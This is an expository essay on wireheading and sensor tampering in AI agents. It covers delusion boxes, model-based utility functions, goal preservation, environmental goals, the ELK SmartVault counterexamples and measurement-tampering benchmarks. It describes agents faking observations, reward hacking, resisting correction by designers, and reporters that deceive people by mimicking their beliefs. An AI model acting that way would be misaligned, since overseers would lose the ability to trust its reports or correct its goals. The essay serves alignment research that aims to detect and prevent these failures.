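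Hibbard came to this idea partly by introspection. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges from his mental model that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film, he sees things that aren't happening, but he uses them to update his model of a make-believe world, and his beliefs about the dogs stay the same.

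### From history to utility

AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the one that explains the history best, and the program may involve chance. If h is the history so far and q is a candidate program, the agent picks

λ(h) = the q with the largest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is a prior that halves with every extra bit of q's length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program one bit longer has half the prior, so to replace this one it would have to give the same observations a probability above 0.256.

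Call the winning program q₀. As it runs, it passes through internal states that the agent doesn't observe directly, and z stands for one possible sequence of them. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, z)

where P(z | h, q₀) is the probability that the program went through the states z, given the history, and u_q₀(h, z) is the score for that history and those states together. In a model of the vault, z could record whether the diamond is on its stand. If the history includes the agent taping a photograph over the lens, the model might give the diamond only an even chance of being there, however many 1s have arrived since. With a score of 1 for a diamond and 0 for none, the utility is 0.5. The calculation works because h includes the agent's actions. Without them, the agent would have no way to take into account that it had blocked its own view.

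The designers can't write u_q₀ in advance, because they don't know what q₀ will be. Hibbard has them write a specification instead, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". Once the agent has a model, it matches the specification to something in that model. Until then, it follows a training function that makes it explore. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard suggests that Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker could provide this function. The knowledge-seeker would only have to learn how the vault works before the agent switches to its real goal.

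### A hidden bit and a delusion box

Hibbard gives two small examples in which such an agent can falsify its observations and has reason not to. In the simpler one, the environment contains a bit, s, which it redraws at random every four steps and otherwise leaves alone. Two more hidden bits keep count of the steps. The agent observes a single bit, o, and each of its actions has three parts:

- a, its guess at what the bit will be at the next step
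- b, which turns a delusion box on or off
- c, the bit that the box displays when it is on

The variable o equals s when the box is off and c when it is on. The agent earns 1 when its previous guess matches "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

This specification could refer to s or to o, so the agent has to learn during training that the two differ. Just after the bit changes, it can turn the box on for a step or two to make o take the opposite value. When it turns the box off, o always returns to its earlier value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for it. The agent then matches the specification to that variable.

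The agent now does better by leaving the box off. It can then be certain of its guess on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, when the environment redraws the bit, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5. If it had matched the specification to o instead of s, it could have made the box display whatever it had guessed and received a utility of 1 at every step. The result therefore depends entirely on whether the agent matches the specification to s or to o.

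The example also allows more use of the box than Hibbard's conclusion suggests. The agent only needs to look once in every four steps, right after the redraw. It could have the box on for the other three and still average 0.875, the same as without the box. Hibbard accepts the related point that in an environment without chance, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe. He replies that our universe does involve chance, so an agent in it can never predict it perfectly.

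In Hibbard's other example, every observation is useful. The agent has to match a bit that it never observes. It sees two other bits, which run through a cycle of seven steps. Two bits can't produce such a cycle by themselves, so the agent infers a third. At every step, the environment has a 1% chance of departing from the pattern. Even one step with the box on makes the agent's estimates slightly less accurate, and leaving it on permanently reduces them to chance. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, even though its goal concerns something they never detect. But Hibbard notes that he argues from two examples and hasn't proved the result for a broad class of agents.

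### The register is in the model too

Everitt and Hutter later gave a more general version of the argument, on condition that utility ignores the state of the agent's sensors. They call everything else in the world the inner state, and the value of an action a is then

sum over inner states of B(inner state | a) × u(inner state)

where B is the agent's probability of reaching that state. The sensors have dropped out of the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with them.

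The argument fails without the condition, because a good model of the vault also contains the register. An agent that scored the model by the register's contents would be world-directed by definition but behave exactly like the register-keeper. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think much the same argument covers both.

They also cover functions that nearly meet the condition. If changing only the sensors can never shift the utility by more than some small amount ε, the value of every action is within ε of what it would be with the sensors intact. Such a function can score each short stretch of the state description separately and add up the scores. If there are a million stretches, each worth between 0 and 1, and the sensors affect three of them, tampering can change the total by at most three. This suits a goal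 like having happy people in as many places as possible, but not guarding a vault, because a single diamond would also take up only a few stretches, so losing it would barely change the total.

### Keeping the goal

Hibbard argues that an agent able to rewrite its own code wouldn't replace a goal such as "keep the diamond safe" with a function that always returns 1. In his set-up, the agent chooses both an action and the program it will run from the next step, and it uses its present utility function to judge the future it expects from each choice. He proves that the agent will keep its program, assuming that the environment can't read or change the program and that the agent switches only for a strict improvement.

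The proof is by contradiction. If a different program were strictly better, it would have to do better after at least one possible next observation. But the original program already picks the best available action and successor after every observation, so no program can do better.

The result covers agents with any utility function, so the register-keeper would keep its interest in the register as firmly as the informed guard would keep its interest in the diamond.

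*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on whether an agent judges the future by its present utility function. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 for ever. To use invented numbers, the agent might win 60% of its games if it never uses the command and 5% if it does, because afterwards it no longer cares about winning.

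| Agent | How it judges the future | Leave goal alone | Use the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using it and not using it, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that any change it makes to itself leaves it acting as well as before, judged by its original goal.

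This improves on Hibbard's proof, which assumed that the agent switches only for a strict improvement. That rule would protect even the ignorant agent, because it always sees a tie. The newer theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. It still assumes that the agent knows what a modification would do, and that modifying itself doesn't affect what it then observes.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the realistic agent's reasoning to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his world model that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, since some people foresee these effects and take the drug anyway.

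An agent can keep its goal and still tamper with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program so that the program reports high reward without a win. A guard's tendency to keep its goal therefore helps only if that goal is about the diamond.

Goal preservation is also a problem when the designers get the utility function wrong, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value may also want to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to convert a goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. The method works for goals that don't include their own preservation. Apart from accepting updates, the agent behaves as it would have under the original goal, provided that swapping the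 goals changes nothing about how the world responds to the agent except the chance that its goal is preserved.

### Editing the model

The guard could also keep its goal and change its beliefs by installing a world model in which nobody can steal the diamond. Its utility according to that model would always be 1.

The argument that an agent will protect its goal also applies to its model, as long as the agent scores possible futures with its present model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes this explicit by giving the utility function two inputs: the history up to now, which determines the model, and a possible future history, which the agent scores using that model. Suppose that under the guard's present model, the diamond has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the guard stays alert and a 0.5 chance if the guard comes to believe that theft is impossible. Installing that belief then scores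 0.5, against 0.9 for staying alert, so the guard refuses.

This seems to imply that an agent would never adopt a better model, because it would judge every change by its present one. Hibbard replies that the rule λ(h) sets the agent's model to the program that best explains its history, so the agent doesn't choose a model by looking ahead. The model changes as the history grows, whether or not the agent would have chosen the change.

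But the learning rule is part of the agent's code, and the agent might want to delete it. Each new model brings a slightly different utility function, since the function is a procedure applied to the model. Suppose a guard's model can't yet distinguish diamonds from good glass copies, so its present utility function gives either one a 1. The guard can foresee that with a finer model it would spend its nights checking for copies, and by its present function that effort would be wasted. It therefore has a reason to stop learning before it can tell diamonds from copies.

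Hibbard calls the general problem an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. One of his remedies is to divide the work between two agents. The first builds a model from records of people talking to many separate assistants, and its only action is to report that model. It can't improve its score by reporting a false model, because the score depends only on a history that is already complete. The second agent then uses the finished model to choose its actions.

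### Scoring the program the world runs on

Hibbard's agent relies on a single model. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, keeps all of AIXI's programs and gives each its own utility. He reasons that the program the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility function can take those two as inputs and doesn't need percepts.

Fitting this into AIXI takes some rearrangement. AIXI's formula first combines the programs to get a probability for each sequence of percepts, and then multiplies that probability by the reward. Mennen moved the reward inside the sum over programs, where he could replace it with a utility U for each program. The value of a plan becomes

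sum over programs q that fit the history of 2^(−length of q) × U(q, actions)

where the actions are the ones that the plan leads to if q is the true program.

Suppose two programs for the vault still fit the guard's percepts, one a single bit longer than the other. The shorter program, in which no thief comes tonight, has twice the weight of the longer one, in which a thief comes. If the guard leaves, the diamond survives only in the shorter program, so leaving is worth 2/3 after dividing by the total weight. If the guard stays, the diamond survives for certain in the shorter program and with probability 0.7 in the longer one, so staying is worth (2 × 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.9. A photograph over the lens would change what the guard sees in both programs, but it wouldn't stop the thief in the longer one. Percepts matter only because they rule out programs that don't fit them.

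Mennen was revising a proposal by Anja, another writer on the same forum, who had replaced AIXI's reward with a utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. He thought this was an improvement, but he saw that the agent would exploit any flaw in its instructions not to tamper. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser has the same weakness.

### Saving the princess

Anja later proved that the two approaches have the same expressive power. In one direction this is obvious, because a function over histories is simply a function over programs and histories that ignores the program. In the other direction, start with a utility for each program and score a history h by averaging over the programs that fit it:

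U(h) = [sum over q that fit h of 2^(−length of q) × U(q, h)] / [sum over q that fit h of 2^(−length of q)]

For every plan, an agent using this function expects the same utility as Mennen's agent does, so it makes the same choices. But even if a computer can approximate each program's utility steadily from below, it might not be able to approximate the converted function U(h) this way, because the sum in the denominator is uncomputable and the estimates could go down as well as up.

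In principle, then, designers could write the informed guard's goal as a list of scores for histories. For example, a night with a photograph over the lens and a reading of 1 would score 0.5. But to fill in the list, they would have to work out which worlds could have produced each history and how probable each one was. This is the "second induction system" that the commenter jimrandomh expected to find hidden inside any adequate utility function over percepts. The scores would also depend on the prior, so if the designers changed their estimate of how often cameras fail, they would have to rewrite the list, whereas Mennen's function could stay the same.

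Anja's example shows how the list could go wrong. The designers want a hero, so they give high scores to the actions and observations they associate with saving a damsel in distress. But the agent is much more likely to get those observations by saving a princess in *Super Mario*. The designers have misjudged which worlds tend to produce the histories they scored. If they assigned a utility to each program instead, they could give a low score to the worlds where the princess is only in a video game.

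Anja proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box merely to delude itself. The proof assumes that the designers identified every environment in which a given action builds a box, and gave that action a score of 0 there. Even then, the agent will take the action if it is useful enough in other likely environments, where it does something else, so the agent could still build a box by mistake.

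### When the history stops

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy exists for any such function that is continuous. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly.

Mennen had already shown why some condition like this is necessary. In his example, an agent chooses a or b at every step. If it first chooses b at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it never chooses b, its utility is 0. Choosing b one step later is always better, so the agent waits forever and gets a utility of 0. As an alternative to a continuity condition, he suggests that the agent pick a plan that comes within a tiny margin of the best possible value and stick to it.

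The 2025 paper's utility functions score histories, so they don't give designers a new way to refer to the diamond. The paper adds a way to score outcomes under programs that stop producing percepts. AIXI has to include such programs because no algorithm can filter them all out. Martin and colleagues interpreted the probability missing because of these programs as the chance of death, and showed that AIXI treats death as a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter let the utility function assign any score to a history that ends.

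Suppose the vault guard can stop a thief only by a method that destroys the guard. If every history that ends scores 0, the guard will never use the method. If a history that ends is scored by the chance that the diamond survives, the guard will use the method whenever that improves the diamond's chances. The second scoring is closer to what the owners want, but somebody has to decide what a history is worth after the agent stops receiving percepts.

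Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They suggest that it could instead represent ignorance, with the program making no prediction about what comes next. They then value a plan by its expected utility under the worst way of filling in the missing probabilities, which is called a Choquet integral.

In one of their examples, the agent's choice depends on whether it treats the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance about what follows. Action 1 always pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before it pays. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If an ending means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst that could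 follow, which is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because this environment never pays less. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it even though it may be fatal.

The ignorance reading makes the value of a plan easier to approximate. But Wyeth and Hutter say that nothing about this reading justifies assuming the worst, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

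### Models chosen for predicting percepts

Hibbard's and Mennen's agents both compute utility from models selected for predicting percepts well, which doesn't guarantee that the models represent the diamond properly. For example, if one program simulates the vault and another, ten bits shorter, only generates the camera's pictures, the shorter one gets about a thousand times the weight when both predict the same pictures.

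Hibbard's agent would choose the shorter program, find no diamond in it to match its specification, and either fail or go on looking. Mennen's agent might do better if U gives the picture program a score of 0 whatever the agent does. The agent's choice would then depend only on the vault program, despite that program's small weight. But if U scores a picture of a diamond as a diamond, the agent will protect the picture.

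One reply is that leaving out the vault is unlikely to make the program shorter, because objects are usually the simplest explanation of pictures. Hibbard's example with the seven-step cycle supports this. He searched 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values for the hidden bits, and only the true rules, which include a bit the agent never sees, reproduced the observations. But the agent needed that bit to predict the observations, because it helped determine them. The agent wouldn't need to model a theft that never affected any percept.

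More generally, if the world contains anything as complex as the agent, no program the agent considers will be exactly true, so it will always compute utility from approximations. This would do little harm if small errors in the model caused only small errors in utility. But that is an assumption about the goal, and the specification that matched s instead of o in Hibbard's example shows how much can depend on a small difference between models.

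Hibbard considers the objection that a wrong model leads to wrong actions. If he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. He concludes that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. That's true of the pistol, which is dangerous to any agent that plans with a bad model. The misled guard's error is harder to notice, and a utility function over the model would not correct it. Hibbard's learning rule might correct it if the guard ran the right experiments during training.

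Designers also have to write the utility function U before anyone has seen the model. Mennen says that all U has to do is compute everything that happens in a given program and evaluate how desirable it is. That is most of the difficulty, because U must be able to find the diamond, if there is one, in any program.

Hibbard's requirement is weaker because he considers only agents that people build to act in the physical world. Their designers know a good deal about that world, and could describe a particular person by name, address, appearance and recordings. People seem to do something similar when they learn a model of their surroundings and attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. Hibbard adds that if the designers knew nothing about the environment, they couldn't write a sensible goal over observations either. Matching such a description to something in the agent's learned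 model is a separate problem, and he assumes that algorithms for it exist.

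## How can designers single out the right object in a learned model?

In his proposal, Hibbard left others to work out how to match a description such as "the diamond in the vault" to something in a model the agent has built for itself. The designers can't open the model and mark the diamond, so they can only show the agent examples, which reach it as percepts.

In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined a teacher who holds objects up to a webcam and tells an AI which ones are strawberries. The teacher means that the thing causing the pixels is a strawberry. The AI could instead learn that a certain pattern of pixels is a strawberry, and then finish its task by putting a picture of one in front of the webcam. He suggested that researchers start with a small version of the problem, by building an algorithm that can fool its own senses and showing that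 it still pursues the real object.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the general problem. (Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI alignment.) A designer wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button when they see one there. An agent that learns to earn this reward has a reason to supply apricots only until it can make a convincing fake, press the button itself, or change how a press affects its percepts. An environmental goal is a goal about the apricot itself, which the agent would still pursue when these shortcuts were available.

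A toy problem shows how training can hide whether an agent cares about an apricot or about its reward. The variable E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate, and R is the reward. During training, the designers keep the agent's actions within a narrow range where certain other variables in the environment stay at zero, so R = E₁. Then they lift the restriction, and the agent finds that it can get reward more easily, without any apricot, by giving those variables certain nonzero values. An ordinary reward learner would probably make apricots during training and switch to the easier method afterwards. The agent must also be able, at some point, to interfere with every one of its senses. Otherwise it could pass the test by caring about a camera image that it had no way to tamper with.

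In the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor and colleagues (2016) illustrate the same problem with a system that has to put food in a room. In their view, all reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) can be seen as a failure to specify environmental goals.

### Why labels favour the button

Even with more and better labelled examples, an agent may learn the wrong concept. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes one person putting objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam while another labels them by pressing a button on seeing a strawberry. The designers want the agent to learn "strawberry", but "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the watcher think of a strawberry" and "whatever makes the button go down" sort the examples in nearly the same way.

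The concepts closest to the button have an advantage because they can explain labeling mistakes. Suppose the watcher slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A concept about strawberries cannot explain that label, but a concept about the button can if the agent understands that people slip on banana peels.

Some invented numbers show how large the advantage can be. The designers collect 1,000 labels, of which 10 are mistakes. The strawberry concept can do no better than expect a mistake 1% of the time, which gives the whole set of labels a probability of

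0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁵

An agent that could predict every slip and misjudgement would give the same labels a probability close to 1. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description, the button concept is therefore more probable unless its description is at least about 81 bits longer than the strawberry concept's. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, this threshold rises to about 810 bits, so collecting more data makes the problem worse. If the labels contained no mistakes, the two concepts would fit equally well, and the prior alone would determine which is more probable.

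The designers could also include examples of known sensor failures. In the vault, they might tape a photograph over the lens, write a 1 into the register, and label both cases "no diamond". This would rule out the goals "the camera shows a diamond" and "the register holds a 1", but not "the person labelling the case believes there is a diamond", since that person knew about the tampering.

Arbital's page describes a more ambitious version, in which the designers widen the agent's range of action in stages, each bringing an easier way to fake the reward. During the early stages, an extra signal, Q, marks each reward the agent has faked. The designers then switch Q off and keep widening the range, hoping the agent has learned a general rule against fakes. The test is informative only if the agent eventually becomes able to interfere with Q too. The agent must also keep improving at the real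 task, because an agent that stopped learning would stop cheating as well.

In a remark on the page, Yudkowsky worried that such an agent might learn only to avoid tampering itself. If someone else interfered with the reward button, he would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of its percepts. Similarly, a vault guard trained not to tamper might never tape up a photograph itself, but ignore one that a thief had put there.

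The agent could also ask a person. Taylor and colleagues discuss "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a program keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and consults a person whenever those hypotheses disagree. A vault guard could ask in words whether its owners care about the diamond or its picture. But Yudkowsky warned that the guard must not settle the question by experiment, because pressing the button with nothing on the pedestal would produce a positive label, just as Cohen and colleagues' sheet of paper produced a high reward. The guarantees for this kind of learning also hold only if one of the program's hypotheses is correct, and in 2016 efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

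### Choosing a cause further back

If concepts near the button fit the labels too well, the designers might forbid them. Yudkowsky considered an algorithm that has to explain the labels by a simple relation to the object on the pedestal, without using its model of the watcher or the button. But the agent might reintroduce the forbidden concept indirectly, by defining a strawberry by very complicated properties of its surface that happen to make the watcher press the button. A good plastic strawberry would then count as a strawberry. To prevent this, the designers could cap the complexity of the concept once it worked well enough, or force the algorithm to keep everything it learned about the watcher in one part of the model. Yudkowsky thought existing machine learning methods might be able to make a start on this.

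He also discussed making the agent conservative, so that it prefers plans similar to those in its training examples. If the strawberries in training all came from the supermarket, the agent would go to the same supermarket and buy the same brand. This would avoid plastic strawberries, but it would also rule out any useful plan that nobody had shown the agent.

Designers can also go too far back in the causal chain. "Things from strawberry farms" fits the examples and is further back from the button than the strawberry is. A vault guard with the goal "a courier brought the diamond here" would have met its goal permanently once the diamond was delivered, whatever happened to it afterwards.

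Taylor and colleagues tried to locate the right cause by what it predicts. Their agent observes a state G in which a person has certainly put a sandwich in the room. A function φ reduces each state of the agent's world model to a short list of numbers, or features, and the utility of a state S is

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

so a state scores higher the closer its features are to those of G. Everything depends on φ. They suggest choosing features that help to predict future observations, and test the idea on three states. In state A there is a real sandwich. In state B there is a printed picture in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person whom the system has tricked into pressing the button. A and B look the same now, but if the system moved the camera, it would see the paper. The features of A and B should therefore differ, and A should score higher.

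This fails in state C, where the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a delusion box that produces exactly what it would have observed in A. Since every future observation is the same in both states, features chosen for prediction can't distinguish C from A.

Taylor and colleagues suggest a repair that uses the moment before the system enters the box. At that point it could still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so its features must be far from A's. If φ can change only slowly from one step to the next, the features can't jump to A's when the system enters the box. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units from A and features can move at most 1 unit per step, C is at least 9 units away and scores −81 or less, while A scores close to 0. But the features could still drift to A's after ten steps in the box. The researchers present the repair as an idea that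 needs formal work and experiments.

### Adding sensors

State B also shows how extra sensors help designers, since the system had to fool a camera, a scale and a person at once, which is harder than fooling a camera alone. Taylor and colleagues still doubt that more elaborate sensors would be enough for highly capable systems.

Suppose that a plan which loses the diamond has a 10% chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others (again, the numbers are invented). With three sensors, the chance of fooling all of them is one in a thousand. That is reassuring if the plan came about by accident, but an agent that looks for good readings considers many plans and picks one that produces them. Out of 10,000 plans that lose the diamond, about ten will fool all three sensors. Six sensors reduce the expected number to 0.01, but it rises to 1 if the agent can consider a million such plans.

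In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's main report on the subject, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) likewise think independent sensors are a sensible precaution but may fail against a system able to carry out very sophisticated plans. They also dislike that owners who have to keep adding sensors are defending the diamond against their own security system.

### The animals in the room

The more recent forum post *Half-baked idea* proposes a way to find the right objects without labels. An AI watches a room full of animals through a camera, and its designers want it to care about the animals, not their images. The AI gets some general properties from the images, such as continuous motion and certain relative speeds and sizes. It then looks for a model of the world that contains objects with these properties.

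One such model contains only the camera's screen, where patches of pixels move about in the right way. The poster proposes choosing the model with the most suitable objects. This favors a model of the world over a model of the screen, because the world has many animals that never appear on camera. The poster admits that the rule needs some limit on complexity, because otherwise an AI could add any number of imaginary animals to its model, but nobody in the discussion supplied such a limit.

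A commenter pointed out that the AI might also wrongly match the chosen properties to atoms or individual cells, and that the proposal leaves too much work to whoever specifies the properties. The poster replied that, by default, people care about things they can easily affect through everyday activities like walking and pushing, so the properties should describe such things. In the poster's example, everything in a video game is made of small coloured balls, which a random process keeps swapping around. Moving a box is easy, but keeping two particular balls together is hard, so an AI looking for easily controlled objects should settle on boxes.

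This is an attractive way to choose between boxes and balls, but it helps less with animals and images. The poster notes that sense data are part of reality, so the best model of the world contains the screen as well as the room. The pixels in that model still move in the right way, and people can easily affect them, for example by walking in front of the camera. So the AI would have found the animals without learning to exclude their images from its goal.

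### Asking the model

Christiano and colleagues instead train the system to answer questions about the diamond, so the designers don't need to locate it themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond from thieves. A trained predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence that leads to a good one. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. One of those sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video could still look good.

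To predict what a camera will show after somebody tampers with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Its internal calculations therefore contain information that people lack. The reporter, a second output that shares those calculations, is meant to extract this information by answering questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If its answers accurately reflected that information, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

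The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues explain what could go wrong by supposing that both the predictor and people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

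One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds where the predictor's model locates the diamond and converts that location into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person would conclude from them. In effect, it applies the person's bridge from video to diamond, even where the predictor has a better one.

In the training cases people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes. A system that relied on the human simulator would again have a reason to pick plans that fool people.

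### A counterexample worked through

The designers might try to separate the two by including cases where an observer is fooled but somebody knows the true answer. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive another person who is watching, and afterwards supplies the label. Say there are 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe.

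If the observer checks three weaknesses at random each time and the operator uses one, the observer will miss 97% of the attacks. A reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers about the attacks it misses, so training will get rid of that reporter. The direct translator will answer correctly each time, as long as the predictor modeled the attack correctly.

But another reporter also gets a perfect score. It simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses before answering. A person could think of the operator's attack, so this reporter finds it. The table shows each reporter's answer when asked whether the diamond is still there.

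| Case | Truth | Simulated observer | Simulated thorough person | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator uses weakness 9 | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI uses an effect in transistors that people don't know about | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because nobody could design or label the third. The last two reporters agree on both of those rows.

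Christiano and colleagues continue this exchange between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. The builder suggests using AI assistants to teach people more, so they could label harder cases. The breaker replies that training a predictor might be a much more efficient way to find things out than anything resembling science, so the predictor could still know things that the people and their assistants don't.

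The builder then also penalises reporters for how they compute their answers. One idea, which resembles Yudkowsky's attempt to move away from the button, is to reward reporters that use variables from early in the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes the video last, after everything that causes it, so a reporter that needs the video is suspicious. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator needs the video.

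This fails against a careful robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can ever detect the theft. Once the predictor has computed the first step, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or people will think so can answer at this point. This wrong reporter therefore uses earlier variables than the direct translator does.

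These are worst cases, and a method that fails in one might still work on most real systems. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that worked on systems of human ability might stop working soon after systems passed that level.

### What feedback on answers can't settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove much of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal diagrams to describe the world and the agent's beliefs about it. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. An honest answer can be mistaken, but the honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information.

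Their example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. The agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the designers check its answers against another station, a capable agent will stop trusting the gauge and estimate the wind from the temperature and rainfall. But the station doesn't measure sunshine, and the designers can't check answers about it, so they can only reward the answers that they themselves find most likely.

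Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will be an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator would believe. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

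The second result gives no probability for this. It also does not rule out methods that do favor some options over others, for instance because they examine an agent's internal workings. It assumes that the agent and its designers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than the one designers may face.

Two other recent methods are designed for training data that leave several possibilities open. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train a model to learn several concepts that all fit its data but disagree about new inputs. In the vault these might be "diamond" and "looks like a diamond", and the owners could look at the cases where the two differ. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, with each evaluator's quality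 given as input, and then asking the model to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. The training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly.

### Catching measurements that lie

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) also tests, with four sets of test cases, how well researchers can get at a model's knowledge of tampering in practice. In one set, each case is a short Python program that represents a vault as a list and puts a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then carry out several operations on the list. Three measurements follow, which are how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

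All three readings can be good even when the diamond is gone. In one program, the protector's code fixes the shine reading at the right value and makes the vault print "Diamond" whatever it contains. The robber takes the diamond, and a rock of the same hardness remains in the vault. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where all three readings are good and the diamond is there.

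The detector learns from 5,000 trusted programs, in which nobody tampers with the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted programs include 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones, with no labels to tell them apart. The rest have at least one bad reading. Roger and colleagues first trained a small language model to predict the readings, then tried several ways of extracting information about the diamond from it. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

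One of Roger and colleagues' methods relies on having several sensors. When the three readings disagree, something like a failed attempt at tampering has probably occurred. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell these cases from the trusted ones. They then used it on cases where all the readings are good, hoping that successful tampering would look similar to failed tampering inside the model.

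On the vault programs, this method and three others beat the simple baselines, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some simple baselines ranked the fakes above the real positives. On a set of ordinary programming problems, where the measurements are tests that the code has to pass, none of the methods came close to the probe trained on the true answers. The language model predicted those tests poorly (an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.97 for the vault's readings), so it may have had little knowledge to extract.

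The method depends on failed tampering attempts, because an agent that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would leave no disagreements to learn from. The method also needs measurements that are accurate when nobody interferes with them, which many tasks don't have.

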